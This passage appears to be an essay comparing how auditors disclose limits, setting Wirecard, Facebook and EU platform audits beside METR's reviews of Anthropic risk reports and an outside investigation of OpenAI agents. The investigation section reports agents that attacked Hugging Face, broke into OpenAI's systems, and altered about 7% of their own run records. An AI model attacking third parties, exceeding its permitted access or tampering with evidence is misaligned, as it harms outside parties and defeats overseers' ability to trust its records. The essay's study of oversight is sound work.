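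METR published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. The updated version no longer lists the miscounted answer as an issue. METR (2026) recommends the original, which covers Anthropic's report as METR received it. Auditors often raise problems that clients fix before publication, and readers of the final report usually don't learn about them. Publishing both versions shows readers what the review changed.

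In October three METR staff members reviewed a different part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

| Section reviewed | What METR used | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic redacted |
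|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | Public evidence, a confidential supplement and answers from an earlier review | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Automated research, August report, with the longer study | The private version, internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had | In the study, most of the evidence METR found most informative |

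Anthropic redacted nothing when METR saw fairly little, but redacted a great deal when METR saw much more. A review without redactions can therefore look more open than a heavily redacted one even though it rests on weaker evidence. It helps to check what the evaluator saw before judging a review by its redactions.

Later work may differ, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. McCandlish described the November study as separate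 from that arrangement. Whether Anthropic could have made the same redactions under the new terms depends on how broadly it reads "architecture".

### The investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist investigate. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

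OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions on 29 July. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI proposed the last question and set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July.

Those limits excluded related behavior during training since May and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had publicly described. They also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

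#### Outside companies

Hugging Face was the most obvious outside party. Its records could have shown what the agents reached, but the extent of the compromise was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues did use Hugging Face's published account to check one date. It gave 13 July as the day the company cut off the agents, which matched the agents' own records.

They had also agreed not to assess whether the agents used the same communication channel to attack anyone else. They left out some of the search terms OpenAI had used to select records, because those terms mention third-party services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident. Readers therefore know that other companies' names came up in the search, but not which ones, or whether those companies were harmed, used or only mentioned.

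Naming the companies early might have exposed them to attack, but a later update could add the names once they had secured their systems.

#### Time and evidence

Extending the review from two days to six, spread over three visits, changed the evidence considerably. On the first two visits, the reviewers worked with about 285 records of agents' runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added 1,196 records, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main channel. Without duplicates, the total was about 1,300.

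If the work had stopped after two days, the conclusions would have rested on roughly 285 of the 1,300 records eventually examined, or 22%. Those records were also unrepresentative because OpenAI had looked for the agents most likely to have taken part in the break-in. An estimate based on them of how many agents joined the attack could have been far too high.

Wijk and colleagues credit OpenAI with sharing more data when they pointed out the gaps. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not use the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

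METR's requirements for a thorough incident investigation, as summarised by The Decoder, include running every model involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior. The OpenAI investigation came close to meeting the requirements for records and interviews. It did not include the main model, and how the behavior arose in training was outside the agreed scope.

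Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the records, and the investigators wrote that they could not rule out alterations they had missed. This is unusual even in financial fraud cases, because the agents under investigation had tampered with the evidence while their owner, as far as anyone knows, was cooperating.

#### How they reported the limits

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It removed some figures and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private report. The investigators paraphrased the rest and marked each paraphrase. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

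Wijk and colleagues answer only the seven questions for the period in scope and express no view on whether OpenAI had fixed its security. OpenAI's report on the incident drew partly on their work, but they state that they had not seen it before publication and do not vouch for it. Without that statement, many readers would have assumed that they had approved OpenAI's report too.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the data. The investigators also admit in a footnote that they knew harsh treatment could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Auditors who depend on a client's goodwill rarely admit in print that it affected their choices, and the admission belongs nearer the front.

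### Comparing the wording

| Engagement | Missing or hidden evidence | Where readers could learn of it | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, Wirecard's accounts to 2018 | Reliable proof of the partner business | Nowhere in the opinions | Accounts presented fairly |
| KPMG, Wirecard | Transaction data held by the partners | The findings on the partner business | Could not verify the transactions |
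| PwC, Facebook to 2017 | Possibly any evidence about app developers; redactions hide the answer | The reference to "Management's Assertion" | Controls effective |
| METR, Anthropic, November 2026 | Evidence that METR saw but could not publish | The opening summary, and a table in the longer study | Risk low; warning threshold plausibly crossed |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI | The main model; events outside the agreed dates; names of some third parties | The opening pages and a section on limitations | Answers to seven questions |

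KPMG's sentence about the transactions is the best of these for a party that won't cooperate, because it states what KPMG could not establish, for which years and because of whom. It would have been better still in a formal disclaimer of opinion, which would have made it harder for Wirecard to claim that KPMG had verified its revenue. The ISA 705 table would have pointed to a disclaimer because Wirecard's partners were responsible for most of the profit.

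METR and Redwood's report is the better model for disclosing topics that both sides agreed to leave out. Its opening page gives the dates examined and the main exclusions, so a journalist who reads only that page still learns of them. It is weaker on other companies, because it mentions the unnamed services only in a footnote about how OpenAI selected its data.

PwC's wording was accurate but the least helpful to readers. An accountant would understand from "based upon", followed by the name of a document, that management chose the criteria, but a Facebook user would not.

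The EU's platform audits under the Digital Services Act raise another problem of wording, because the auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty. Suppose an audit covers 50 duties, and the auditor gives 44 positive conclusions and four positive conclusions with comments, but can't assess the last two duties because an outside moderation firm won't share the evidence. The platform could truthfully announce that it had received no negative conclusions. Article 37 requires the auditor to explain the two gaps, but someone who saw only the totals would have to add them up to notice that two were missing. A summary of such an audit should report four totals: positive, positive with comments, negative and not audited.

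These cases don't show how often leaving out another company leads to harm. The Wirecard and Facebook cases became famous because something went wrong. If 1,000 audits each excluded an important supplier and ten ended in scandal, newspapers would cover those ten, and someone who read only the coverage would think every exclusion ended badly. METR's reviews have the opposite bias, since they exist only where a developer was willing to let outsiders in.

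A better estimate would need a comparison group. Kravet's research on company takeovers had one because some buyers left the acquired business out of their control assessments and others included it. Frontier AI has few developers and almost no published audits that cover their suppliers, so nobody can yet make the same comparison.
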